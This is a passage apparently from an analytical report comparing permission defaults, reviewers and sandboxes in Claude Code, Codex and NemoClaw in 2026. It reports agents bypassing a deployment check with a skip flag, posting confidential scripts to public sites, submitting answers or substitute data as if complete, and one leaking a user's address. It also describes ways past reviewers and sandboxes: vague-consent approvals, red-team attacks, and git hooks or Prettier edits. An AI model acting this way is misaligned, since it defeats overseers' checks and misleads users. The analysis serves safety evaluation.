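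Other results are harder to reconcile with well-judged trust. Developers working on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm approved six of the seven types without close review more often than other developers did. Of the developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. This difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents.

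Developers who reviewed code carefully weren't clearly more careful with prompts either. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved some type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the rest, and the difference could easily be chance. Like the rejected plans, this suggests that developers pay attention to the code and the approach rather than to individual commands. That makes some sense, because a bad line of code stays in the project where they can find it later, but a command that sends a password to a stranger may leave no trace in the code.

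The survey relies on volunteers describing their own behaviour, and Wu and colleagues kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing incomplete, duplicate and suspicious ones. People may also be poor judges of their own attention. In interviews and other preliminary research with 12 people, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that users often did not notice their own lapses in oversight. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference.

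A third explanation is that people can't understand the prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that Claude Code's default shows the raw text of a command, which technical users can judge but others typically can't. This would fit the testers' poor results early in their sessions. In the survey, developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line displays of changes) approved four sensitive types of action without close review less often than those who didn't. Diffs may give them something concrete to check, or people who inspect diffs may be more careful anyway.

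Separating these explanations would require a different experiment. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the user catches them. Anthropic's study did something similar, but in the wrong setting for this purpose. A better study would recruit developers who agree to see occasional fake prompts at random points while they work on their own projects. Some prompts would propose dangerous commands and others merely unusual ones, to test whether developers can tell them apart. Researchers would also record how long each prompt stayed open and ask developers afterwards what the command would have done.

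If fatigue is the problem, users should catch most dangerous commands at first, then miss more and answer faster as prompts accumulate. If they don't understand the commands, they should catch few dangerous ones from the start, even when they take their time. If their trust is justified, they should approve quickly on a disposable test machine and still catch most dangerous commands on a live system.

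The answer matters because the remedy depends on it. Fewer prompts would help tired users, clearer prompts would help confused ones, and users whose trust is justified may need neither. The existing evidence shows that the old default protected people much less than its design suggests, but not that fatigue is the main reason.

### The five questions, answered for Claude Code's old default

These answers describe Claude Code on an individual plan in the summer of 2026, before 14 August, with the default settings.

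1. What can it reach? The agent's file tools start with the folder where the user launched it. An approved shell command can reach much further, because the sandbox is off and the command runs with the user's own rights.

2. What does it do without asking? It reads and searches files in that folder and runs a fixed set of read-only commands. Everything the user has approved with "don't ask again" joins the list, so two people who never opened the settings can have quite different agents after a month.

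3. What checks it? The prompt is an enforced control, but the quality of the check depends entirely on the person who answers it.

4. Can anyone stop it or undo what it has done? The user can refuse an action or interrupt a turn. She can review and reverse edits to the project if she uses version control, which stores earlier copies of the files, but this won't recover data that a command has sent elsewhere.

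5. Who can change the setting? The user can loosen it from within any prompt that offers "don't ask again". An administrator can prohibit bypass mode, and a team can share permission rules by storing them with the project's code. In bypass mode, the agent can also edit the folder that holds Claude Code's project settings without a prompt. Anthropic can change the default in an update, and on 14 August it began starting new sessions on individual and team plans with the automatic reviewer in charge of approvals.

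## Claude Code's automatic reviewer and the change of default in August 2026

Anthropic released Claude Code's automatic reviewer in March 2026 as an optional setting called auto mode. It began as a research preview for Team subscribers, according to Techzine's *Claude Code gets auto mode to reduce interruptions*. At the time, Anthropic said it was meant mainly for people who were already skipping every permission prompt. Less than five months later, Anthropic made auto mode the default for people who had never chosen a setting.

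### From a request to a decision

When the agent requests an action, Claude Code works through four steps. Their order here follows Anthropic's documentation of November 2026 and differs little from the March design.

1. It applies the user's own rules. A prohibition blocks the action, an "ask" rule brings up a prompt, and a narrow permission, such as one for `npm test`, lets the action run. While auto mode is on, Claude Code suspends broad permissions, such as those for the whole shell or every Python command, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the reviewer.
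2. It lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder without review, on the reasoning that version control lets the user inspect the edits later. Edits to a few sensitive places, including Claude Code's own settings, still go to the reviewer.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and actions in connected services. A fast filter gives a one-word answer, to block or to allow, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt. If the answer is to allow, the action runs.
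4. If the filter flags the action, the same model receives the same material again and reasons in writing before it decides.

Most actions never reach the fourth step, which keeps the reviewer fast and cheap to run. In March the reviewer ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and by November its default model was Sonnet 5.

The reviewer's instructions list actions to block, with more than 20 entries in March and more than 40 by November. They include destroying data, sending it to outsiders, weakening security, and interfering with shared systems. By default the reviewer trusts only the project folder and the online repositories connected to it, and treats every other destination as external.

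The reviewer's instructions tell it to work out what a command would do. If the agent writes a script and runs it, the reviewer is supposed to judge the script's contents. It therefore has a chance of catching reworded commands that get around a permission rule.

### What the reviewer receives

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic leaves out the explanations because an agent could use them to argue for a bad action, for instance by claiming that the user had already approved it. It leaves out the tool results because an attacker's text usually enters the conversation through them.

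For example, a file might tell the agent to send the project's passwords to a web address "for validation". If the agent tries to do this, the reviewer receives the attempted action but not the file. The reviewer can still block the action because the user never asked for it.

Anthropic also tested the reviewer with other inputs. When it received the agent's messages and the tool results as well, it did worse on real cases of overreach. When it received only the agent's actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. The user's messages are therefore essential to the design, although the command reviewer that OpenClaw introduced in the spring works without them.

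The drawback is that the reviewer can't determine where a detail came from. If the agent cancels "job abc123", for example, the reviewer has no way to check whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it. Anthropic has since filled some of these gaps. Before a command that would discard unsaved work runs, Claude Code itself now checks the state of the project and gives the reviewer the result.

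A separate program scans web pages, files and other tool results for signs of prompt injection before the agent receives them. When it finds something suspicious, it adds a warning to stick to the user's request. The suspicious text stays in the conversation, and the agent may ignore the warning, so this part of auto mode is not an enforced control.

### After a block

When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer method instead of a way around the block. Usually the user doesn't have to do anything. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and permission prompts return until the user approves an action. The user can also open a list of recently blocked actions and approve one for the agent to retry.

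In an unattended run, nobody is there to answer a prompt. In March, Claude Code ended such a run once the run reached the limit, which Anthropic called a backstop against an agent that keeps pushing towards something the user wouldn't want. By November, Anthropic had removed this backstop, and the agent continued without the blocked action. This helps when a job keeps triggering false alarms, but it also gives a misdirected agent more attempts.

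The user can lift many blocks by typing her approval in the conversation. She has to name both the action and whatever makes it dangerous, so "you can force-push" is not enough unless she also names the branch. The approval normally covers one action. She can also forbid actions this way. If she writes "don't push", the reviewer should block any push until she lifts the ban.

But the reviewer takes these bans from the conversation each time it checks an action, and compaction can remove the message that contains one. Summer Yue blamed this failure for the loss of her email. Auto mode is an improvement because the reviewer checks the agent's actions against an instruction like hers, but compaction can remove that instruction for both the agent and the reviewer at once. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a firm guarantee.

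Anthropic's incident log includes cases that the company says the reviewer would block. In one, an agent prepared to share a script for debugging by posting it on GitHub Gist, a code-sharing site. The script might have been confidential, and the user hadn't asked the agent to share it outside the company. In another, a preliminary check stopped an agent from deploying new software, so the agent tried again with an option that skips the check.

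These cases predate the reviewer, so they illustrate its purpose but don't test it. In August, Anthropic described three actions that the reviewer had stopped inside the company. In one, which closely resembled the Gist case, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and turned to a public code-sharing site. In another, an agent tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods (units of running software) and had queued deletions that would have wiped out training jobs on hundreds of processors.

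### The error rates of March 2026

Anthropic published error rates for the filter alone and for both stages together.

| Test material | What the rate measures | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of overreach | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

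The second stage reviews only actions that the filter has flagged, so it can't catch one that the filter let through. It reduces false alarms but adds misses, because it releases some flagged actions that should have been blocked. In the 10,000 real actions, it cut false alarms from about 850 to 40.

Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous. The filter alone would block about nine of them and about 850 harmless ones. Both stages together would block about eight dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. Developers would probably switch off a reviewer that blocked 850 harmless actions, so letting one more dangerous action through is defensible. Still, five out of six blocks would be false alarms, which is a good reason to let the agent continue after a block.

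For the same reason, a block is weak evidence that the reviewer has prevented any harm. The software company Gusto found a block in about 10% of its sessions, and Anthropic took this as evidence that the reviewer was "doing real work". But with a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one block.

The 17% is the most important figure in the table and also the least certain. It corresponds to nine misses in 52 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The filter's 6.6% is not a whole number of cases out of 52, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.

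The choice of cases could also make the reviewer look better than it is. Employees had refused these actions or somebody had flagged them afterwards, so the cases leave out overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic also tuned the filter on these cases, and software usually does better on the examples its developers used to adjust it. The rate for synthetic cases is more precise, with an interval of roughly 4% to 7%, but those cases are invented and all involve sending data out.

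### Vague consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user says "Clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed code changes), and the agent tries a force-push, which can overwrite the history of the shared code. The reviewer identifies the force-push correctly but accepts the vague request as permission. It can make the same mistake when the user has approved a similar action earlier.

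Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the reviewer's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks, because people rarely spell out every step they want. A reviewer that required exact wording would block much of what they had asked for, and one that accepts a general request will sometimes approve a step they would have refused.

*Ajar* (2026), a study of defences for agents, tested the reviewer by instructing the agent to propose particular actions. When the instruction was in the user's message, the reviewer allowed every action the researchers tried, so they moved the instruction to the system prompt to get a judgement on the action itself. Allowing what a user requests is reasonable when she understands the request, but it gives little protection to someone who pastes in instructions from a stranger.

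In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on deliberately vague requests. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, consists of tasks in running and maintaining software. Each request makes the user's aim clear but doesn't specify which things the agent should change, how far the effects may reach, or how much risk is acceptable. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the dangerous actions (95% confidence interval: 73.8% to 87.4%).

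Part of the problem was that many actions never reached the reviewer. Auto mode allows edits to project files without review, and these made up 36.8% of all actions that changed something. On tasks to clear away leftover material, the miss rate was 92.9%, because agents that lacked the usual command edited the system's record files instead.

The reviewer also did badly on the actions it did examine. It blocked 29.7% of the dangerous ones, a miss rate of 70.3%, and 31.9% of the harmless ones. On these tasks, it was no better at picking out dangerous actions than random blocking would have been.

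Ji and colleagues say that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the two tests used very different material. They wrote their tasks to be ambiguous, and someone had to decide what each imaginary user had authorised. They also tested the early April version, before Anthropic made the improvements described below. The 81% is therefore a poor estimate for an ordinary session. But vague requests are common in ordinary work. "Clean up old branches", one of the requests in Anthropic's incident log, would fit well in the benchmark. And in November, edits inside the project folder still skipped the reviewer.

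### The tests behind the change of default

In August, Anthropic published several more tests alongside the tester experiment described earlier.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the project. Apollo then repeated the test with a second set that Anthropic had never had access to. The improved reviewer caught about half of the attacks that the original version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the original had caught.

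Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. That figure includes the attacks Anthropic had used to improve the reviewer, so the result on the second set is better evidence that the reviewer learned something general. Anthropic warns that the 7% does not apply to ordinary use, since Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses. Apollo Research's own account, *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), confirms the exercise but gives no rates. It raises the question of what it means for a user to authorise an action, so the problem of vague consent was still open in July.

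Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and assessed how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. Harm graded 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

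Only this test measures harm in real work, but it compares people who chose different settings. In March, Anthropic had told users to review high-stakes work themselves. If users followed that advice, the manual group would have included more work on live databases, where serious harm is more likely. Anthropic found a gap at every level of severity, so this is less likely to explain all of it. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode. Without the number of sessions, readers can't tell how much of the gap might be due to chance.

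Anthropic commissioned a prompt injection test comparing Claude Code with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which has its own automatic reviewer. The testing company Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios in which hostile text was meant to make the agent do something irreversible, such as leaking data or committing fraud. It ran each scenario 10 times, using the versions of both products available on 17 July.

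| Product and model | Setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% |
| Claude Code with Anthropic's latest models | All prompts bypassed | 0.09% on average |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Automatic review | 5.83% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Full access | 19.03% |

Claude did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the test provides little evidence about how well Claude Code's reviewer works. Almost no attack on Claude succeeded even with every prompt bypassed, so auto mode had hardly anything left to stop. Codex's reviewer made a much bigger difference, cutting successful attacks by more than two thirds.

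The set-up also limits the comparison. Trajectory Labs tested both products with the same browser connection, which it had built, and left out the protections in the companies' own browser extensions. Anthropic therefore describes the results as a measurement of the underlying models. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on browser tasks, where the missing protections might have helped. OpenAI also released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the comparison, and Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that this could change the results.

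Willison worries more about prompt injection than about accidents, and wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved it. Later in August, he reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that Rehberger says works 80% of the time. The zero in the table therefore applies to those 72 scenarios, not to prompt injection in general.

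### When the default changed

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | Anthropic offers auto mode as an option |
| 14 August | It becomes the default for new Claude Code sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans |
| By 28 September (v2.1.283) | It becomes the default on every plan and cloud provider, for sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor |
| Late October | Anthropic begins making it the default in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans |
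| By 12 November (v2.1.302) | Unattended runs start in manual mode unless the user has chosen another mode |

The version numbers have to be dated from outside sources. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, checked v2.1.246 on 26 August and v2.1.322 on 12 November. Aleinikov (2026), in *Claude Code Modes Compared*, described v2.1.283 on 28 September. The second step in the rollout therefore came between late August and late September, about when Anthropic had said it would. The October date comes from an update to the August announcement, in which Anthropic said the rollout to other apps would begin the following week.

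Users who had already picked a default kept it, although Claude Code may ask them once whether they want to switch. Everyone else gets a notice the first time a session starts in auto mode. A project's settings files can't turn auto mode on, so a downloaded project can't loosen the user's settings this way.

In manual mode, an unattended run refuses any action that needs approval unless the user approved it beforehand or set up another way to answer approval requests. Before v2.1.302, some unattended runs could start in auto mode, for example when the user had turned off the program's usage reporting. The newer rule is stricter, which is sensible because nobody is present to notice the reviewer's mistakes. Anthropic also keeps manual mode as the default for organisations that use its configuration for HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of health records.

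### Anthropic's case and its own warning

Anthropic argues that the reviewer is at least as safe as an average user who clicks through prompts, and the evidence supports this. The gap in the tester experiment is too large to be due only to the experiment's flaws, although the later tests are weaker evidence than Anthropic suggests.

But the change didn't automatically reach the people for whom Anthropic first designed auto mode, because anyone who starts Claude Code with the flag that skips all prompts still skips them. Anthropic mostly moved people who were still getting prompts. Many of them gained some protection, because auto mode suspends the broad shell permissions they had written, but those who actually read each prompt lost a check that worked for them.

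Anthropic's advice about auto mode is also hard to reconcile with making it the default for everyone. In March, Anthropic said that auto mode should not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure, and in its August post announcing the new default, it still advised people to review such changes themselves. When auto mode launched, Anthropic recommended using it in isolated environments. The new default applies whether Claude Code runs on a spare machine or on a laptop that can reach a company's live database.

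Experienced users deal with this by changing their settings. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about customers, describes an engineer at Gusto who switches out of auto mode and checks each action by hand when he works on production infrastructure. At Garner Health, a manager set the reviewer not to approve messages to other people. Both had to know about the risk and act on it, which someone who keeps the default settings will not do.

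The reviewer offers some protection here, since its block list includes production deployments and commands that tear down servers. The user then has to type an approval that names the action, which takes more thought than clicking "Yes". But the reviewer, which is worst at judging consent, has to decide whether the approval is specific enough.

Anthropic could follow its own advice more closely by shipping Claude Code with a short list of "ask" rules for production systems. These rules still trigger a prompt in auto mode, and a few prompts a week probably wouldn't tire anyone. The rules would miss some reworded commands, and plenty of people would approve the prompts without looking. But careful users would get a chance to check the command first, which they now get only if they know how to ask for it.

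### The five questions, answered for Claude Code's new default

These answers describe an interactive Claude Code session in November 2026, with the default settings.

1. What can it reach? The agent can reach about as much as before, because the sandbox is still off. The first time the agent's file tools try to read something outside the project folder, Claude Code asks the user whether to allow it.

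2. What does it do without asking? It edits project files, runs any command the reviewer allows and installs software that the project already lists. It can also push code to the main branch of the project's repository. In March, the reviewer's list told it to block such pushes, so this part of the default has become looser.

3. What checks it? The reviewer is an enforced control for everything except reading files, editing the project and whatever the user's narrow permissions cover. When a command would delete something like the whole home directory, Claude Code asks the user directly and refuses if she doesn't respond within two minutes.

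4. Can anyone stop it or undo what it has done? The user can interrupt the agent or return to manual mode with a keyboard shortcut. A block prevents an action and reverses nothing that came before it, and version control helps no more than it did under the old default.

5. Who can change the setting? The user can, and an administrator can turn auto mode off for everyone. An administrator's deny rule is stronger than an instruction to the reviewer. According to Anthropic, developers can override some of an organisation's instructions to the reviewer with exceptions of their own, but not a deny rule in the settings that the organisation manages. The agent can't edit Claude Code's settings files unless the reviewer allows it. Anthropic can replace the reviewer's model or rules, and it can turn auto mode off from its own servers, in which case new sessions start in manual mode.

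## Sandboxes as the default in Codex and NemoClaw

Claude Code's reviewer judges actions one at a time and sometimes misjudges them. A vendor can instead decide in advance which files and network addresses an agent can reach, and let it work freely within those limits. OpenAI's Codex starts in such a sandbox, and so does OpenClaw if the user installs it through NemoClaw, a package from NVIDIA.

### Codex's starting configuration

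OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, an engineering post of 18 November 2026, is the newest account of the defaults. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* lists Codex version 0.169.1 for the same day. The main settings in the post match those in OpenAI's more detailed June documentation, *Agent approvals & security*.

| Setting | Default for a project under version control |
|---|---|
| Writing files | The project folder and temporary folders, except for a few protected subfolders |
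| Reading files | Everything the user's own account can read |
| Network | Off for commands; web search uses an index of pages that OpenAI maintains |
| Approval | Codex asks before a command goes beyond these limits |
| Who answers | The user |

The protected subfolders include `.codex`, which holds Codex's settings for the project, and `.git`, which holds the project's history and hooks. Hooks are scripts that Git runs automatically at certain moments. If the agent could edit these subfolders, it could loosen its own limits or leave behind a script that later runs outside the sandbox.

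Codex has broad read access because compilers and other tools depend on files all over the machine. OpenAI accepts that the agent may therefore be able to read a file of access keys. With the network off, a command can't upload those keys, so a user who turns on network access to avoid some prompts also removes the main protection for her keys. OpenAI lets her make particular files unreadable to the agent, but she has to set this up herself.

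Codex recommends read-only access for projects without version control. This is a sensible default because the agent then gets write access mostly where the user can recover an earlier version.

### Auto-review and Full Access

A sandbox reduces the number of prompts but doesn't eliminate them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from Codex's use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and ran without a prompt. Under the default settings, each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user.

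OpenAI released Auto-review in April 2026 to answer such requests. A separate Codex agent considers what the user wanted, the security policy and the action's likely effects. According to the June documentation, it refuses critical-risk actions and allows high-risk ones only if the user has sufficiently authorised them. If the review fails or times out, the action doesn't run. In the sample, Auto-review approved 713 requests and refused seven. After the refusals, the main agent found a safer method in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three, so users were interrupted three times instead of 720.

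Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach. Its miss rate of about 10% isn't closely comparable with the 17% for Claude Code's reviewer, which was measured on real cases. The sandbox removes the need for most Auto-review decisions, but approved commands run outside it, so it can't limit the harm from a wrong approval. Trębacz and colleagues also report that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and they warn against treating it as a guarantee.

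Auto-review was still optional in September. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions guide, recommends starting with "Ask for approval". In the desktop app, Auto-review and Full Access each appeared in the menu only after the user enabled it in the settings.

Full Access removes both the sandbox and the prompts. The agent can use the network freely and edit any file on the computer that the user can edit. Its web search also switches to live pages by default, which exposes the agent to more text from strangers. This leaves the model's training as the main safeguard, and Codex did far worse in this setting in Trajectory Labs' injection test.

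Trębacz and colleagues say that frustration with prompts drives people to this setting. Others keep the sandbox but write broad exceptions to it. A sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python" to run outside the sandbox. Anthropic found the same kind of rule among Claude Code's users. One person at OpenAI had given standing permission to `codex exec --yolo`, which starts a second Codex with no sandbox and no prompts. OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises users who get too many approval requests to make narrow additions to what the sandbox allows, such as one more writable folder.

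OpenAI doesn't use the public default for its own staff. Its *Running Codex safely* describes a configuration that turns on Auto-review, rules out Full Access and lets the agent connect to a managed list of expected addresses. This is probably a better compromise than either prompts or Full Access, but somebody has to maintain the list, and a person working alone has no administrator to do it.

### OpenClaw inside NemoClaw

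OpenClaw normally runs commands on the user's own computer without a sandbox, but NemoClaw puts the agent in one before the agent first starts. NVIDIA's pages describe its own product and are not independent test results.

According to NVIDIA's *What Is the Simplest Way to Add Privacy and Security Controls* (2026), the agent can write only to the folders `/sandbox` and `/tmp`, and other system paths are read-only. NVIDIA's *Network Policies* (October 2026 edition) adds that the Linux feature that enforces these limits applies on a "best-effort basis", so they may be weaker on a system that doesn't fully support it.

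The agent can connect only to listed addresses. NVIDIA's *How do I stop an autonomous AI agent from making arbitrary outbound* (2026) explains that each rule can specify the program making the connection and the type of request as well as the address. OpenClaw, for example, can read its own documentation site but can't post anything to it. When the agent tries an address that isn't on the list, the process is as follows:

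1. OpenShell, the software that enforces the policy, blocks the connection and logs it.
2. A terminal screen shows the operator the address, the port and the program that made the request.
3. The operator approves or denies it. A denial reaches the agent as a network error.
4. After an approval, the address stays open for the rest of the session, according to NVIDIA's *Which Runtime Surfaces Blocked AI Agent Network Requests to an Operator* (2026).

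If the operator is asleep, the connection stays blocked, whereas OpenClaw on its own would go ahead.

The list depends on the tier chosen during setup. The default tier, "Balanced", allows the main registries for Python and JavaScript packages, a site for AI models, and web search if the user has selected a provider. The user has to add GitHub and the messaging apps. In April, NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026) listed GitHub and Telegram among the default addresses, so NVIDIA tightened this default during the year.

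Another tier, "Personal", lets any program in the sandbox connect to almost any address on the two ports used for web traffic, without an approval prompt. NVIDIA warns that the agent could use this access to send the user's data to an arbitrary service, and reserves the tier for trusted work with trusted data. Someone setting up a personal assistant at home could easily assume from the name that the tier is meant for them, but an assistant that reads their email regularly handles untrusted text from strangers.

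NemoClaw also keeps the access keys for AI model providers outside the sandbox and adds them to outgoing requests. The agent never receives the keys, so it can't leak them if it is hijacked, but it can still run up a bill by making requests.

### One task in both products

Suppose a user asks for a report on her company's sales. The agent has to install a charting package for Python, turn a spreadsheet into a report and publish it on GitHub.

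| Step | Codex, default settings | NemoClaw, Balanced tier |
|---|---|---|
| Read the spreadsheet | No prompt | No prompt, once the file is in the sandbox |
| Install the package | Asks the user to approve the command | No prompt, because the tier includes the Python registry |
| Write the report | No prompt | No prompt |
| Record it in the project's history | Asks the user, because `.git` is read-only | No prompt |
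| Upload it to GitHub | Asks the user to approve the command | Asks the operator to approve the address |

NemoClaw handles package installation better because it keeps the package's code in the sandbox, although it doesn't ask the user to approve the package. In Codex, an approved installation runs outside the sandbox, so any installation script runs with the user's own permissions.

Codex's prompt is more useful for the upload because it shows the command, which may show her where the report is going. NemoClaw's prompt identifies GitHub and the program trying to connect. Once the operator approves the address, an agent with a GitHub login could upload something else later in the session without another prompt.

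### What a sandbox cannot judge

Neither sandbox would stop the agent from including customers' names that the user meant to leave out of the report. The prompt before the upload might make her check the report, but it shows a command or an address, not the report's contents. The agent could also overwrite the original spreadsheet, since it has permission to change files in that folder.

A change made inside the sandbox can also cause harm outside it later. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that adds malicious code to the project's copy of Prettier, a program that formats code. Git often ignores the folder that contains Prettier, so the change may not appear in the list of modified files. If the user's editor runs Prettier whenever she saves a file, the malicious code then runs outside the sandbox.

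A sandbox is weakest where the agent has to use an account, such as Summer Yue's mailbox. NemoClaw can restrict some services to read-only requests, but an agent meant to clear an inbox also needs permission to delete. Deleting an old newsletter uses the same address and type of request as deleting a letter from the school.

For connected apps, Codex always asks before taking an action that the tool's developer has labelled destructive. This protection is partial because it depends on the developer labelling actions correctly. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes separate settings that determine when the agent may read from a connected account or act in it.

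Every address on the list also lets an agent reach more. GitLab, which sells a coding platform with its own agent sandbox, points out that an agent that takes over an allowed service can also use that service's connections. NemoClaw's basic list includes ClawHub, so the agent can still download a malicious skill. The sandbox confines the skill's scripts, but the agent may follow the skill's written instructions in any account it can use.

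Sandboxes can also fail outright. Outside researchers found a possible way for Codex agents to act with their users' full permissions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

### The cost in completed work

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, a paper from August, measured how much work agents complete under restrictions. They tested 12 models, each in a coding agent such as Codex or Claude Code, on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. The tasks involve typed commands, for example to build a program or set up a web server. Each agent attempted every task three times at each of three levels:

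- At the open level, the agent ran as root, the administrator account that can change anything on the machine, with no limits on files or network.
- At the middle level, it ran as an ordinary user, still without added file or network limits.
- At the strict level, it ran as an ordinary user with fewer privileges, could write only to a few folders, and could reach only 205 listed domains and its own vendor's service.

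The operating system enforced the limits, so the results compare open and restricted conditions rather than agents that obeyed a policy and agents that broke it. The averages below are calculated from the paper's figures for each agent.

| Agent | Tasks completed, open | Ordinary user | Strict | Added cost, open to strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 | 73.7% | 61.4% | 59.4% | 32% (median) |
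| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 83.9% | 72.3% | 74.2% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 77.5% | 68.2% | 65.2% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 73.4% | 60.3% | 55.1% | 21% |
| Grok 4.5 in Grok Build | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% | 167% |

On average, the agents completed about 66 of the 89 tasks without restrictions and 53 under the strict policy, a loss of about one in five. Most of the loss came from giving up the administrator account, before any new limits on files or network access. Someone who runs an agent on her laptop from an ordinary account already works without administrator access, so the better comparison for her is between the middle and strict levels, where the average fell by only two percentage points. Four of the 12 agents did slightly better at the strict level, so chance may account for much of that difference. The median rise in cost between those two levels was about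 10%.

A reasonable first estimate is that a sandbox with a generous list of allowed addresses would make such a user lose two tasks in 100 and pay a tenth more in model fees. The strict policy allowed GitHub and the main package registries. Codex's default gives commands no network access, and the standard solutions to 36 of the 89 tasks need some, so an unattended Codex would probably fail far more tasks. With a user present, it might fail fewer than the test suggests, since it can ask for an exception. The agents in the test couldn't ask, and nobody had told them about the limits.

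The loss was also concentrated in certain tasks. Seven had become impossible, for instance because the instructions required a program in a protected system folder. The researchers confirmed that the other 82 were still solvable. For 50 of these, the standard solution still worked, and completion fell only slightly, from 73.8% to 71.8%. For the remaining 32, which needed a different approach, completion fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. A company could first run its usual procedures in the sandbox without an agent to find out which jobs an agent is likely to fail more often there.

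Blocked agents rarely gave up. On the 82 solvable tasks, the share of runs that timed out rose from 12.0% to 16.4%, while the share that stopped early hardly changed. Davidovich and colleagues read 200 restricted runs of two tasks and traced nearly all the added cost to workarounds, such as building tools from source or finding substitute data. Substitute data should worry users because a report based on it can look finished. In 13 runs of another task, agents submitted the expected answer although the policy blocked the dataset they were supposed to count. They may have memorised the answer, but the runs don't establish how they got it.

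Accomplish AI, the researchers' employer, paid for the study. The study measures how many tasks are lost to restrictions but not how much harm the restrictions prevent, so it can't show whether they are worthwhile. With two tasks in 100 lost, though, they wouldn't have to prevent much harm to be worthwhile on a machine that holds anything important.

### The five questions, answered for Codex and NemoClaw

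These answers describe Codex on a user's own computer in November 2026 and NemoClaw in October 2026, both with default settings.

1. What can it reach? Codex can read almost anything the user can, but it can write only to the project and temporary folders, and its commands have no network access. NemoClaw's agent can write to its two folders and connect to the listed addresses. In both products, any account the user connects adds to this.

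2. What does it do without asking? Codex edits and deletes project files and runs local commands. NemoClaw's network prompts cover unlisted addresses, so they don't hold back a command that stays in the sandbox or uses a listed address.

3. What checks it? The sandbox is an enforced control in both products, and a person decides about exceptions. That person can approve without reading, as Claude Code's users often did, but she gets fewer chances to make this mistake.

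4. Can anyone stop it or undo what it has done? The user can refuse any request to cross the boundary. Codex's protection of `.git` means that a sandboxed command can't erase the project's saved history, so she can recover committed files but not unsaved work. If she copied files into NemoClaw's sandbox, the originals are still outside it. Neither product can recall a published report.

5. Who can change the setting? The user can switch Codex to Full Access, unless an administrator has ruled it out. NemoClaw's operator can change tiers or add addresses from outside the sandbox. The agent has less power over its own limits than in OpenClaw's usual setup, because Codex protects its project settings and NemoClaw's policy is managed from the host computer. Both vendors can change the defaults in an update.

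## Standing permissions from ordinary users: the Muse keyboard sale and an experiment with 113 people

A sandbox gives little protection when an agent's job is to write to strangers from its user's own account. The agent is then limited mainly by the permissions the user has given it, and most people who will give such permissions aren't programmers. On 8 September 2026, Meta released Muse, a personal agent for the general public. Less than three weeks later, a user discovered that Muse had agreed to sell his keyboard and had given his address to the buyer.

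### What Muse asks by default

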